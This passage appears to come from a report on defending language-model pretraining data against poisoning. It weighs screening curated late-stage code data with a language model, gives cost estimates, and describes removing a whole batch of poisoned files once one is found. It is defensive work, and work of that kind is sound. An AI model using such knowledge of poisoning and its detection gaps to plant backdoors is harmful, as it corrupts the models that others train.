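Stricter checks make more sense for the smaller, carefully selected data that many developers use late in pretraining. Poison may have more effect at that stage, and there is less data to check, so the cost is lower. At the prices above, screening a 400-billion-token selection like UltraData-Code's with a language model would cost about $110,000 to $590,000. The developer could still use a broader and fresher corpus for the main run, but that corpus would remain exposed to poisoning.

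The most worthwhile measures against a small attack are probably those that can remove a whole batch of poison at once. If a search for repeated associations turns up one malicious file, the builder can use good source records to find the other 249 and remove them all, losing only the ordinary code that shares their source.
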